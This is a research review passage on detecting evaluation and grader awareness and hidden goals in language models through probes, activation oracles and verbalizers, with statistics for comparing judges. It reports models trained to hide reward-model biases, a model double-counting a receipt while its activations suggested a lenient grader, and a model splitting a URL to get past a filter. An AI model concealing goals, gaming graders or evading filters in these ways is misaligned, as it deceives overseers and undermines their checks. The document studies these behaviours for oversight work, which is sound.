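The probe is a direction that separates the moments before the original model mentions a test from similar moments without such a remark. The Jacobian Lens score compares two lists of words:

score = log P(evaluation words) − log P(deployment words)

The first list includes "benchmark" and "graded", and the second includes "customer" and "production". The researchers average the score over the middle and later layers. The oracle's score comes from the evaluation-or-deployment question described earlier. On Triggers, no method did measurably better than chance.

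The BBH column is misleading because each prompt's opening word ("Answer" or "Make") is enough to predict the marker almost perfectly. At the first token of the message, the model has seen only this word of the task. The oracle's best readout there scored 0.967 with no added system prompt, which would look nearly perfect on its own, but only 0.103 with the X100 system prompt. That one extra sentence reversed which opening word the oracle associated with evaluation.

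The medians are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best version of each method using results on these same datasets. As a control for the probes, they tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. The 95th percentile of these directions, again taking the median over the four datasets, was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. The highest median for any probe at any position was 0.687, at the first token of the user's message, where there is almost nothing yet to recognize.

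One of the probes also worked well for steering. It came from 16 pairs of sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering with it towards evaluation raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. But without steering, the same probe predicted the marker no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485. The steering tests in the previous section therefore can't show that a reading follows the state in an unsteered model.

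### The oracle with its training switched off

An activation oracle is the original model plus an adapter, a small set of added weights that contains everything learned in oracle training. With the adapter off, the model still receives the activation and the question but has no training in reading activations. Its score shows how much of the oracle's result could have come without that training.

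With the oracle's best question and layer, the model without the adapter had an AUC of 0.362, compared with 0.632 for the oracle. An AUC below 0.5 means that the scores tend to rank cases backwards, and reversing them would give 1 − 0.362 = 0.638, slightly better than the oracle. Nobody would know to reverse them without labels, so the oracle's training did help by getting the direction right, but it did not make the two groups of prompts easier to separate.

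The model without the adapter reached 0.580 with its own best combination of question and layer. This comparison is fairer because the researchers had chosen the oracle's combination in the same way. They conclude that the oracle adds at most a little information.

An NLA needs a similar baseline, and the nearest equivalent is the verbalizer after its warm start but before reinforcement learning, the main phase of training. If a judge does equally well with that version, reinforcement learning has not improved the judge's verdicts.

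### Why the methods may have failed

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods cannot yet reliably detect unverbalized evaluation awareness. They also call their setting easy in several respects, because the model relies on conspicuous cues and prints a sign of its judgment.

The weak results against neutral directions and the adapter-off baseline support that conclusion. But the methods may have worked on the original model and failed to transfer. The two phases of training changed the model considerably, and its transcripts are often two to five times shorter than the original's. A useful check would be to train a probe on some of the marked and unmarked prompts and test it on the rest. If the probe did well, the information would be in the activations and the existing methods would be missing it. The ten probes in the study can't settle this, because the researchers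 deliberately kept them from learning about the marker.

Another explanation is that the marker is a poor label for belief. On Triggers, the original model wrote that the user might be testing it in 27% of transcripts, but the trained model printed the marker in only 4.8%. If the trained model still has the same suspicions, a good detector would flag many prompts labeled negative. This could explain the chance-level results on Triggers, but not all of the results. The marker does follow test-like questions, yet even the better of the two probes trained on remarks about such questions reached a median of only 0.642.

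A different model organism could provide more reliable labels for a narrower situation. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations, and to treat any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026) used the same approach to study unverbalized awareness. They sampled additional responses to find transcripts in which the model wrote type hints without mentioning an evaluation. A known trigger makes it easier to say when the model should recognize a test. However, the label is available only in coding tasks, and a judge that merely detected the company's name could score well.

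The model might also recognize the test only after the point where the researchers read its activations. If so, later activations should predict the marker better, but they mostly did not. The best probe's median AUC fell from 0.661 just before the reasoning to 0.519 halfway through it. This is some evidence against late recognition, but not strong, because the researchers sampled only a few positions in the reasoning and could have missed a brief suspicion.

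Some labels may also depend on chance. The researchers ran the same 200 prompts from each of several datasets eight times and found that the marker rates stayed stable, so they used one run per prompt as the label. But a stable overall rate doesn't mean that the same prompts get the marker each time. If every EvalAwareBench prompt had an 11.9% chance of producing a marker, the rate would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

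√(0.119 × 0.881 / 200) = 2.3 percentage points

The observed figure was 1.9 points, only a little lower. On BBH, the same calculation gives 3.4 points, but the observed figure was 1.1, so the prompt seems to determine most labels there. Eight runs give only a rough estimate, but many EvalAwareBench labels may depend on random choices the model makes while writing, which no method could predict from an activation taken beforehand.

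The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these methods can't reliably predict the marker, and weaker evidence that they can't detect awareness. It doesn't directly test the NLA-based judge, because Donnelly and colleagues didn't include an NLA.

Anyone adding one would have to choose which model the verbalizer starts from. A verbalizer copied from the trained model might also fail to mention evaluations. Starting from the original model avoids this problem, but the verbalizer would then have to read activations from a model it was not trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of the same model, though they did not study it carefully. Testing both verbalizers on the same prompts would show how much the choice matters.

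### Finding a hidden goal

When a model has a hidden goal, the right answer is the same for every prompt, and the test is whether an investigator can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such an audit on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, using a model organism that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model had been trained on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

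The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. Its tools varied by condition and included conversation with the target model, an NLA, a search of the training data, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into a fixed set of features. To win, the agent had to establish in its final report that Haiku had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that Haiku puts chocolate in every recipe.

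Anthropic reports in its announcement that agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got Haiku to show one of its odd preferences, ran the NLA across the response, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

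The NLA mainly helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The SAE was less useful because it had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained both tools on general text that did not include the invented documents.

The results with training data show that the win rate depends heavily on the auditor. When agents had only the pretraining documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately, so the NLA gave them no benefit. When they also had the data from later training, they won less often. They seemed to expect misalignment to come from the later stages and searched mostly there. The NLA raised the win rate in this case.

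The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read activations just before the midpoint of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The NLAs at two-thirds depth missed the motive, though they still often mentioned Haiku's individual preferences. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have no such research to guide the choice of layer, so the 12–15% comes from a favourable case. Nobody has shown that two-thirds depth, where the evaluation-awareness judge reads, is the best layer for detecting evaluation awareness.

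### What counts as a win

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. An earlier version of the grading rules came from an audit in which successful agents relied on training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this version gave too little credit to agents that showed Haiku's awareness through its activations, so they added a clause accepting that evidence. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with them. They then froze the rules and graded all the runs.

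The change is reasonable, because an agent without access to training data would otherwise have trouble proving its case even when it was right. But it also lets an agent win by citing an NLA explanation in which the model appears to label its own behaviour as reward-model bias. The audit then partly assumes that such explanations describe what the target model represents, which is what a test of NLAs should establish. Grading the same reports under both sets of rules would show how much the clause matters.

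In this experiment, the explanations could have come from what the verbalizer had already learned about the fictional study, because it began as a copy of the altered Haiku. It may have reproduced that information when given a recipe with chocolate. It sometimes mentioned the Oxford study even when the prompt was a generic question about hidden goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this inherited knowledge and suggest that NLA training elicits it.

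Whether an idea comes from the activation or the verbalizer may not matter much to an auditor, since either source reveals something the model learned. It matters a lot for a judge of evaluation awareness, because a verbalizer that has learned that its model is often tested might mention tests for any prompt, whatever the activation contains. Researchers could check for this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer. The failure at two-thirds depth suggests that the activation contributes something, provided that the NLA there also started from the altered Haiku.

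The audit doesn't measure false alarms, and neither do the secret-word tests, because every agent investigated a model that had the hidden goal. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### How the training method affects the result

Both of these tests rely on a small number of altered models, and the way researchers alter a model can make the hidden trait easier or harder to detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training 61 altered versions of two open models, each with about a billion parameters. Each version had one of three harmless quirks: it treated false facts about baking cakes as true, favored Italian food, or brought up submarines in military contexts.

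For each quirk, the researchers used seven training methods. Six came from running three common kinds of extra training on a finished model, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data: imitating example conversations, training on synthetic documents, and DPO. For the seventh, which was closer to how a quirk might arise naturally, they repeated the DPO stage of the model's original training after changing part of the data to contain the quirk. They also trained 96 more models to imitate organisms with the quirk, some of which had it only through a prompt.

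A model that shows its quirk more often would probably be easier to read, so the researchers adjusted training until the versions showed it at similar rates. With a few exceptions, these rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the version with altered original training. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared in unrelated conversations. An investigator could often guess the submarine quirk from ordinary outputs of the models trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

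They then tried to identify each quirk with activation oracles, steering, the Jacobian Lens and a similar tool called the logit lens. They gave the oracles activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that did not know the quirk read the oracle's answers and guessed what it was, and a separate judge checked the guess.

In most comparisons, the easiest version of a quirk was substantially easier to read than the hardest. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool, but organisms with altered original training were often harder to read, and models that had learned by imitation were generally much harder. Good results on organisms made with the usual methods may therefore overstate how well a tool would find a goal that arose in ordinary training. The oracles' scores on the secret-word models raise the same concern, because those models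 also came from narrow extra training.

Some differences between organisms are noise from training. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in three different orders to see how much the results varied. When they compared models trained with and without unrelated data, they checked the differences against a separate noise floor for each quirk. A difference below the floor could be due to chance, and a floor measured for one quirk may not hold for another.

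The tests of Qwen and Haiku measure something somewhat different from this study. Szablewski and colleagues looked for a quirk while it was inactive, usually by comparing the altered model with its original. This can show that a model has an unusual tendency, but a judge of evaluation awareness has to decide whether a state is present on a particular prompt. Their altered models are also much smaller than Qwen3.5-27B, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

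Even so, the study's narrow scope is a reason not to treat either result as a general measure of a method's accuracy. The Qwen experiment used one base model and one training procedure, and the Haiku audit used one hidden goal. Donnelly and colleagues recommend repeating their work with other models and training methods, but note that each organism takes a lot of work because every stage needs checking. Retraining the same organism two or three times with different random seeds would be a smaller first step, and would show whether the gap between the Jacobian Lens's 0.717 and the oracle's 0.632 is larger than the variation from training alone.

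## Cross-tabulating the judge against an independent one

Since model organisms take so much work to build, researchers often check an explanation-based judge against a text judge instead. They run both judges on the same transcripts and count how often the two agree, which is quick and needs no labels. But without labels, this doesn't reveal which judge is right when they disagree, or whether they are right when they agree.

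### The four cells

Each judge either flags a transcript or doesn't, so every transcript falls into one of four cells:

| | Text judge flags | Text judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based judge flags | Both | Explanation only |
| Explanation-based judge does not flag | Text only | Neither |

The explanation-only cell is the reason for using activations. If it were always empty, a developer could run the text judge alone and miss nothing. Unverbalized awareness belongs in this cell because the suspicion of being tested appears in the model's activations but not in its text.

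The judge's false alarms also tend to fall in this cell. If the verbalizer produces a suspicion the model didn't have, or the grader misclassifies a description of an exam as a suspicion, the transcript will usually contain no matching remark, so the text judge won't flag it. A discovery and a false alarm then look the same, because in both cases an explanation mentions a test and the model's text doesn't.

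The text-only cell is often small, but it can reveal clear failures. If a model writes "this must be a test" and the explanation-based judge doesn't flag the transcript, the judge has probably missed a real case. Opus 4.6's blackmail transcripts must include some transcripts like this, since the NLA rate there was lower than the rate of written remarks. The cell for transcripts that neither judge flagged is usually the largest, and it includes any cases that both missed.

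The size of each cell depends on what the text judge is asked to detect. If it only records explicit mentions of a test, almost every unwritten suspicion will fall in the explanation-only cell. If it predicts whether the model suspects a test, it can also use the prompt and the model's actions, so it may flag many of the same transcripts. A large explanation-only cell therefore doesn't show that detecting these suspicions required the activations if the text judge only recorded explicit mentions.

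Separate flag rates don't determine the cells either. If one judge flags 65 of 200 transcripts and the other flags 21, they may share anywhere from 0 to 21 flags. Comparisons that give only a rate for each judge, such as the one of Opus 4.6 on sixteen evaluations, leave the overlap unknown unless one of the rates is zero.

### One table, two worlds

In an invented example, an explanation-based judge and a text judge read the same 200 transcripts, and the target model is in the state of interest in 100 of them. Both judges flag 19 transcripts, the explanation-based judge alone flags 46, the text judge alone flags 2, and neither flags 133. They agree on 152 of the 200, or 76%.

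Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both judges leave most transcripts unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.760, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge flagged transcripts at random at its own rate. The explanation-based judge flags 32.5% of transcripts and the text judge flags 10.5%, so p_e = 0.325 × 0.105 + 0.675 × 0.895 = 0.638. Kappa is therefore (0.760 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638), or 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

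Kappa is low, at 0.34, mainly because the two judges flag transcripts at different rates. Even if all 21 of the text judge's flags were among the other judge's 65, kappa would be only 0.39. The other judge also flags most of the transcripts that the text judge flags, but it flags many more besides.

Neither figure shows who is right about those others. The same pooled table could come from either of these two worlds:

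| | Both | Explanation only | Text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, state present | 18 | 42 | 2 | 38 |
| World A, state absent | 1 | 4 | 0 | 95 |
| World B, state present | 18 | 4 | 2 | 76 |
| World B, state absent | 1 | 42 | 0 | 57 |
| Pooled, either world | 19 | 46 | 2 | 133 |

In world A, the explanation-based judge flags 60 of the 100 transcripts with the state and clears 95 of the 100 without it, so it is right 77.5% of the time. In world B, it flags only 22 of the 100 with the state and clears 57 of the 100 without it, so it is right 39.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The text judge has a sensitivity of 20%, a specificity of 99% and an accuracy of 59.5% in both worlds.

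World B could arise if the explanation-based judge flagged transcripts because they were about testing. Suppose many of the transcripts without the state contained requests to write exam questions or design a benchmark. The explanation-based judge would flag them, the text judge would not, and a researcher without labels might report 46 cases of hidden awareness. A researcher who has only this table needs labels to tell the two worlds apart.

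To estimate the explanation-based judge's sensitivity, a researcher has to label a random sample from the neither cell as well as the 67 transcripts that at least one judge flagged, and weight each cell by its size. Labeling only the 67 would save time and would be enough to tell world A from world B, because 42 of the 46 explanation-only flags are correct in world A and only 4 in world B. But it would greatly overstate the judge's sensitivity, because all the true cases it leaves out are in the neither cell. In world A, the researcher would find 62 true cases, of which the explanation-based judge caught 60, an apparent sensitivity of 97%. In world B, the apparent figure would be 22 of 24, or 92%, when the true sensitivity is 22%.

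### McNemar's test

Once every transcript has a label, McNemar's test can show whether one judge is right more often than the other by more than chance. It ignores the transcripts on which both judges are right or both are wrong. If the judges were equally accurate, each remaining transcript would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. With *b* transcripts on which only the explanation-based judge is right and *c* on which only the text judge is right, the test statistic is

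χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

In world A, the explanation-based judge alone is right on the 42 true cases that only it flagged. The text judge alone is right on six transcripts, made up of two true cases that only it flagged and four false alarms that it avoided. The statistic is therefore 36² / 48 = 27. In world B, the explanation-based judge alone is right on 4 transcripts and the text judge alone on 44, so the statistic is 33.3. Either result would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. The explanation-based judge is 18 percentage points more accurate than the text judge in world A (95% confidence interval about 12 to 24) and 20 points less accurate in world B.

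A common mistake is to apply the test to the flags, comparing the 46 explanation-only cases with the 2 text-only cases. This gives a large statistic, 40.3, in both worlds, but it shows only that one judge flags more transcripts than the other.

The test on correctness also depends on the mix of cases. In world A, the advantage comes entirely from transcripts with the state, where the counts are 42 and 2. On transcripts without the state, the counts are 0 and 4, which slightly favours the text judge, though a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Reporting the two groups separately lets readers estimate how the judges would compare where the state is rarer.

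### How rarity changes the explanation-only cell

Developers would normally use these judges on transcripts where the state is much rarer than 50%. If the judges in world A keep the same error rates, the results change as follows:

| Share with the state | Explanation-only flags per 1,000 transcripts | Share of those flags that are correct | Accuracy, explanation-based judge | Accuracy, text judge |
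|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 230 | 91% | 77.5% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 78 | 54% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| 1% | 44 | 10% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

The explanation-only cell contains 42% of the transcripts with the state and 4% of those without it. Out of every 1,000 transcripts, it therefore contains 42 true cases and 36 false ones at 10% prevalence, and about 4 true cases and 40 false ones at 1%.

These figures are sensitive to the 4% false-alarm rate, which comes from only four false alarms in 100 transcripts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%, so at 1% prevalence the share of flags that are correct could range from about 4% to 21%. Researchers who plan to use a judge on rare cases need many more negative examples than positive ones.

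Agreement between the same two judges rises as the state becomes rarer, from 76% at 50% prevalence to 92% at 10% and 96% at 1%, because there are more transcripts that neither flags. Kappa stays between 0.33 and 0.37.

Even at 1% prevalence, the explanation-based judge may be worth running, because it catches three times as many true cases as the text judge and a developer may be willing to review ten transcripts to find one. But if the developer reports the size of the explanation-only cell as the amount of hidden awareness, the estimate will be about ten times the number of true cases in that cell.

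### What makes two judges independent

A second judge is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. Among transcripts that all have the state, or that all lack it, an error by one judge should not make an error by the other more likely. In symbols,

P(both flag | state) = P(explanation-based judge flags | state) × P(text judge flags | state)

and the same must hold for transcripts without the state. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

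The two judges are more likely to err independently if researchers give them different inputs, build them on different model families and write their prompts separately. None of these steps guarantees independence. A model computes its activations from the transcript, so an explanation of those activations can repeat a misleading detail that the text judge also reads. Judges from different companies may have learned similar ideas about what a test looks like. And if both judges use a definition that counts recognizing a benchmark's format as awareness, they will make the same mistake whenever a model recognizes a format without suspecting a test.

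Shared mistakes make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of transcripts, and half the transcripts have the state:

| | Both judges wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 68% | 0.36 | 94% |
| Mostly shared errors | 15% | 90% | 0.80 | 83% |

Each judge is wrong 20% of the time, even in the pair with a kappa of 0.80, which looks far more reliable. Agreement raises the chance that a verdict is correct from 80% to 94% if the judges are independent, but only to 83% if they share errors.

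EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, found a clear case of one model's knowledge being used in place of another's. Its researchers chose 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and half of which it had answered wrongly every time. They paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the questions Gemma had answered correctly and true for the rest, but its wording could not reveal which.

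Three judges from different model families still separated the lies from the honest replies with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUC of about 0.82. Within the questions the judge could answer, and within those it couldn't, its ability to detect lies was indistinguishable from chance. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Their knowledge gaps overlapped heavily. When one model couldn't answer a question, the other couldn't either about 96% of the time, compared with roughly 23% across all questions.

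A judge of evaluation awareness could take the same shortcut. If a scenario looks like a test to the text judge, the judge may conclude that the target model noticed too. The verbalizer may make the same inference from the details it recovers from an activation. Both judges would then flag every contrived story, including those the target model took at face value. Using judges from different companies would not fully solve this, since models from different families shared the relevant knowledge in EleutherAI's experiment.

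### How strong a text judge can be

The comparison also depends on how good the text judge is. EleutherAI's retrospective covers Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest in July 2026 in which nineteen teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could read and question the suspect model and use a weaker judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities.

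EleutherAI's text method asks the judge to answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, and separately to rewrite the reply as a list of factual claims. The judge then decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It does this twice, with the order of the two options swapped, to cancel out any preference for the first option.

The table averages AUCs over three model families on the contest's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus:

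| Method | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's baseline text judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Contest's best baseline probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, text method | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, text method plus model internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The method with internals scores 0.187 higher than the baseline text judge, but only 0.019 higher than EleutherAI's own text method. A researcher who compared it only with the baseline might have credited the internals with an improvement that came mostly from better use of the text. Its lead over EleutherAI's text method is larger in balanced accuracy (0.890 against 0.832), so the internals may have improved the final yes-or-no decisions more than the ranking of cases.

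The internal signals were also limited. One was the suspect model's preference for "yes" or "no" when asked whether its own reply had been honest. The other was a linear probe, which EleutherAI used only when a transcript involved tools and contained no factual claims to check. It did so because its probes worked well in some settings and failed in others. Each of the five probes it later tested gave deceptive replies lower scores than honest ones on at least one dataset.

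These results don't show that text judges would do as well on evaluation awareness. Most of the lies concerned facts about the world, such as the capital of Wyoming, which a judge can check from its own knowledge. A judge has no similar fact to check when a model silently suspects it is being tested. EleutherAI doubts that anyone can solve lie detection robustly without looking at model internals. The scores are also probably a little too high, since the team tried about 290 detectors and used the validation leaderboard to guide its choices. The listed methods did not include explanation-based judges.

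Text judges can also disagree with one another. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more verbalized evaluation awareness than in other recent models, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. A cross-tabulation against a single text judge could therefore give quite different results with another judge. Running two or three, and tuning each on separate labelled cases, would show how much the explanation-only cell depends on the choice of judge.

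### Estimating accuracy without labels

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have two tests for a disease and no perfect test to check them against. They can use latent-class methods, which treat the true disease state as an unobserved variable and estimate each test's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between the tests.

Two judges and one group of transcripts don't provide enough information to work out how accurate each judge is. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The four cells add up to a known total, so they supply only three independent numbers. Worlds A and B are two of the many solutions that fit those numbers.

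In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that a second group with a different prevalence can solve this problem. The second group adds three numbers and one unknown, making six of each. Their method assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and that the judges are conditionally independent. Researchers must also assume that the judges do better than chance, because the equations fit equally well if every flag means the state is absent.

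A second group can be useful even without the full method. If prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, the explanation-based judge's flag rate would fall from 32.5% to 10.5% in world A but rise to 41% in world B. A researcher who knew only that the new group had the state less often could tell the two worlds apart. Ordinary user traffic can serve as this group, but only if no other difference in the traffic changes the judge's error rates. This condition is hard to meet because evaluations and user messages often differ in format.

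Conditional independence can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a researcher applies Hui and Walter's method to world A, with one group at 50% prevalence, another at 10%, and so many transcripts that sampling error is negligible:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the two groups | 50% and 10% | 35% and 10% |
| Sensitivity, explanation-based judge | 60% | 90% |
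| Specificity, explanation-based judge | 95% | 98% |
| Sensitivity, text judge | 20% | 30% |
| Specificity, text judge | 99% | 100% |

The method badly overestimates the explanation-based judge's sensitivity because the two judges tend to catch the same obvious cases. If they were independent, both would flag 12 of the 100 transcripts with the state, but in world A both flag 18. The method can fit the extra overlap only by estimating that the state is rarer and the judges more sensitive than they are.

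The estimates also fit the data almost perfectly, but with six numbers and six unknowns, no data are left to check the assumptions. The only sign of a problem is the text judge's estimated false-alarm rate of −0.1%, which is impossible but too small to notice in a real sample.

With a third judge, two groups give 14 numbers for estimating eight unknowns, so researchers can test whether the judges' errors are independent or allow for some shared errors. A linear probe is an obvious candidate, but it uses the same activations as the verbalizer and may share its mistakes. For evaluation awareness, latent-class estimates are most useful for checking how much the conclusions depend on assumptions about shared errors. A modest random sample of labelled transcripts would provide more information about accuracy.

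### Grader awareness in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The most detailed comparison by a developer is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. It concerns grader awareness, which is when a model recognizes during training that something will score its work. The researchers used coding tasks to study a version of the model that differed in important ways from the final one. They divided the training environments into two groups, according to whether the risk of the model exploiting its grader was high or low.

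They applied the same 50-token procedure as in the Opus 4.6 study to each transcript. A second Claude grader then decided whether the transcript really showed unverbalized grader awareness, and whether that awareness was "nominal" (the model merely noted a grader) or "exploitative" (the model considered how to satisfy one). Awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. The model almost never mentioned it in its text.

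The second grader received a summary of the environment and transcript, the positive explanations, and the text around the relevant tokens. This context can help it reject false alarms, such as when the task is about grading software, but it also means the final verdict doesn't depend on the explanations alone. If the grader could recognize a high-risk environment from the summary, this could have biased its verdicts and accounted for part of the difference between environments.

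For a text-based comparison, Anthropic used a monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain. During training, the monitor's flag rate and both kinds of NLA-measured awareness rose in the high-risk environments. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA.

The parallel rise is some evidence that the two measures are related, but they could have risen on different episodes. The monitor's criterion was also narrower than the NLA-based judge's. A model can expect a grader without inventing any instructions, so many of the extra NLA flags could be correct without meeting the monitor's criterion.

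For a second check, the researchers built linear probes by subtracting the activation for "The Assistant is writing code:" from activations for similar sentences that mentioned training or grading. They then used the probes to score the same 50 tokens in each transcript. In the high-risk environments, transcripts that the NLA-based judge had flagged scored higher than those it hadn't. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer's references to graders were random. But both methods use the same activations, so both could respond to code that only mentioned tests or scores.

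Anthropic presents the rates from this analysis in charts, not in the text. The analysis includes no test on cases with known answers and no table showing how often the NLA and the monitor flagged the same episode. Readers therefore can't fill in the four cells or use the published results to distinguish world A from world B.

Other experiments in the card provide indirect support. Readings were low in transcripts from Anthropic's own use of the model, so the judge doesn't detect grader awareness in all coding work. Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. This suggests that representations of grading affect the model's style, but it doesn't show whether any individual verdict is correct. When the researchers made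 training prompts more like real use, these habits became less common while the NLA reading fell only modestly. Anthropic concludes that something besides grader awareness also affects these habits.

### Other comparisons in the 2026 cards

The same card compares three measures of evaluation awareness on transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits:

- the share of 300 sampled tokens whose NLA explanations mention awareness
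- a combined score from three linear probes
- the model's own estimate, in a follow-up question, of how likely the transcript was to be an evaluation

All three measures distinguished audits from real coding sessions. They also rose, and the model spontaneously mentioned tests more often, in scenarios that Claude Mythos Preview scored as more suspicious. But the correlations between the three measures across transcripts were positive but small. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy or flawed.

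Two good measures can also correlate weakly when nearly every case has the state. Suppose the two independent judges are each right 80% of the time. If half the transcripts have the state, their verdicts correlate at 0.36. If 90% have it, the correlation falls to 0.17, although both judges are as accurate as before. Awareness was generally high in the audits, so this may explain part of the result. Including real sessions would add variation, but the measures could then also agree because of differences in format.

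The measures disagreed most on audits that Anthropic had built from real coding sessions. Probe scores were comparable for these audits and real sessions, while the NLA readings and the follow-up ratings were markedly higher for the audits. Those two measures may agree because both rely on a language model that can work out from the content that a scenario is artificial, which a linear probe can't do. The probes could also be missing subtle suspicions, since one of them came from a single pair of sentences about testing. On the earlier Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that about 30% of such audits scored no higher on its probes than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probes couldn't tell them apart.

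False alarms also complicate flag rates from other models. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news summary, reports that Opus 4.8's activations indicated awareness of being graded in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. A judge with world A's false-alarm rate would flag 5% of episodes even if the model was never aware. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary, reports signs of private suspicion in about 29% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 7.6% discussed earlier was a share of turns. A transcript with many turns has more chances to contain a flag than a single turn does, so a cross-tabulation needs both judges to give verdicts on the same unit.

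The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives examples but no comparable rates. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator access to an NLA and told it to look for activations that conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or contained more than its visible behaviour showed. Most of the transcripts had already triggered other monitors. In one, the model was checking expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it said it would add a note about the overlap, while an NLA explanation read "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't include the note.

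This search was designed to find cases for the explanation-only cell, so it can't show how large that cell is or how many of its flags are correct. A text judge could also have caught part of the problem, because the broken promise is visible in the transcript. Only the supposed motive comes from the activations. The Mythos 5 card has a similar case, in which the model split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. The explanations described the trick, but a careful reader of the command would also have noticed it.

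In the Mythos 5 analysis, Claude models supplied the behaviour under study, the explanations, the second-pass verdicts and the suspiciousness scores. Models from one family share much of their training and may share assumptions about what counts as a test or a grader, so agreement in these comparisons may show only that the family is consistent. Checking whether a Claude judge favours work labelled as Claude's would not settle this, because two models can make the same mistake without favouring Claude's work.

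Outside testers reduce the problem but don't remove it. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without prompting, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of evaluations. When prompted to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. Neither figure shows whether Opus 5 recognized the remaining evaluations as tests without saying so, which an explanation-based judge has to determine. To check such a judge, Anthropic could publish the four counts from cross-tabulating the judge's verdicts with those of another company's text judge, along with independent labels for a random sample from each cell.

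## Practical problems in running the judge

A disagreement with a text judge doesn't show which part of an explanation-based judge failed. The verbalizer may have written something false, the grader may have misread it, or the combining rule may have let one stray sentence decide the verdict. Developers can check these steps one at a time, and most of the checks take few resources compared with generating the explanations.

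### Habits from the warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt they used to get Claude Opus 4.5's warm-start guesses "deliberately leads the witness". It asks for the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words and suggests kinds of features to look for, including the text's genre. They accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary documents, where there are no assistant's thoughts for Claude to second-guess.

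The suggestion about genre could affect measurements of evaluation awareness. One explanation that the grader counted as awareness included "genre is 2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context". This may reflect evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, or the verbalizer may just have been naming the genre, as the warm start trained it to do.

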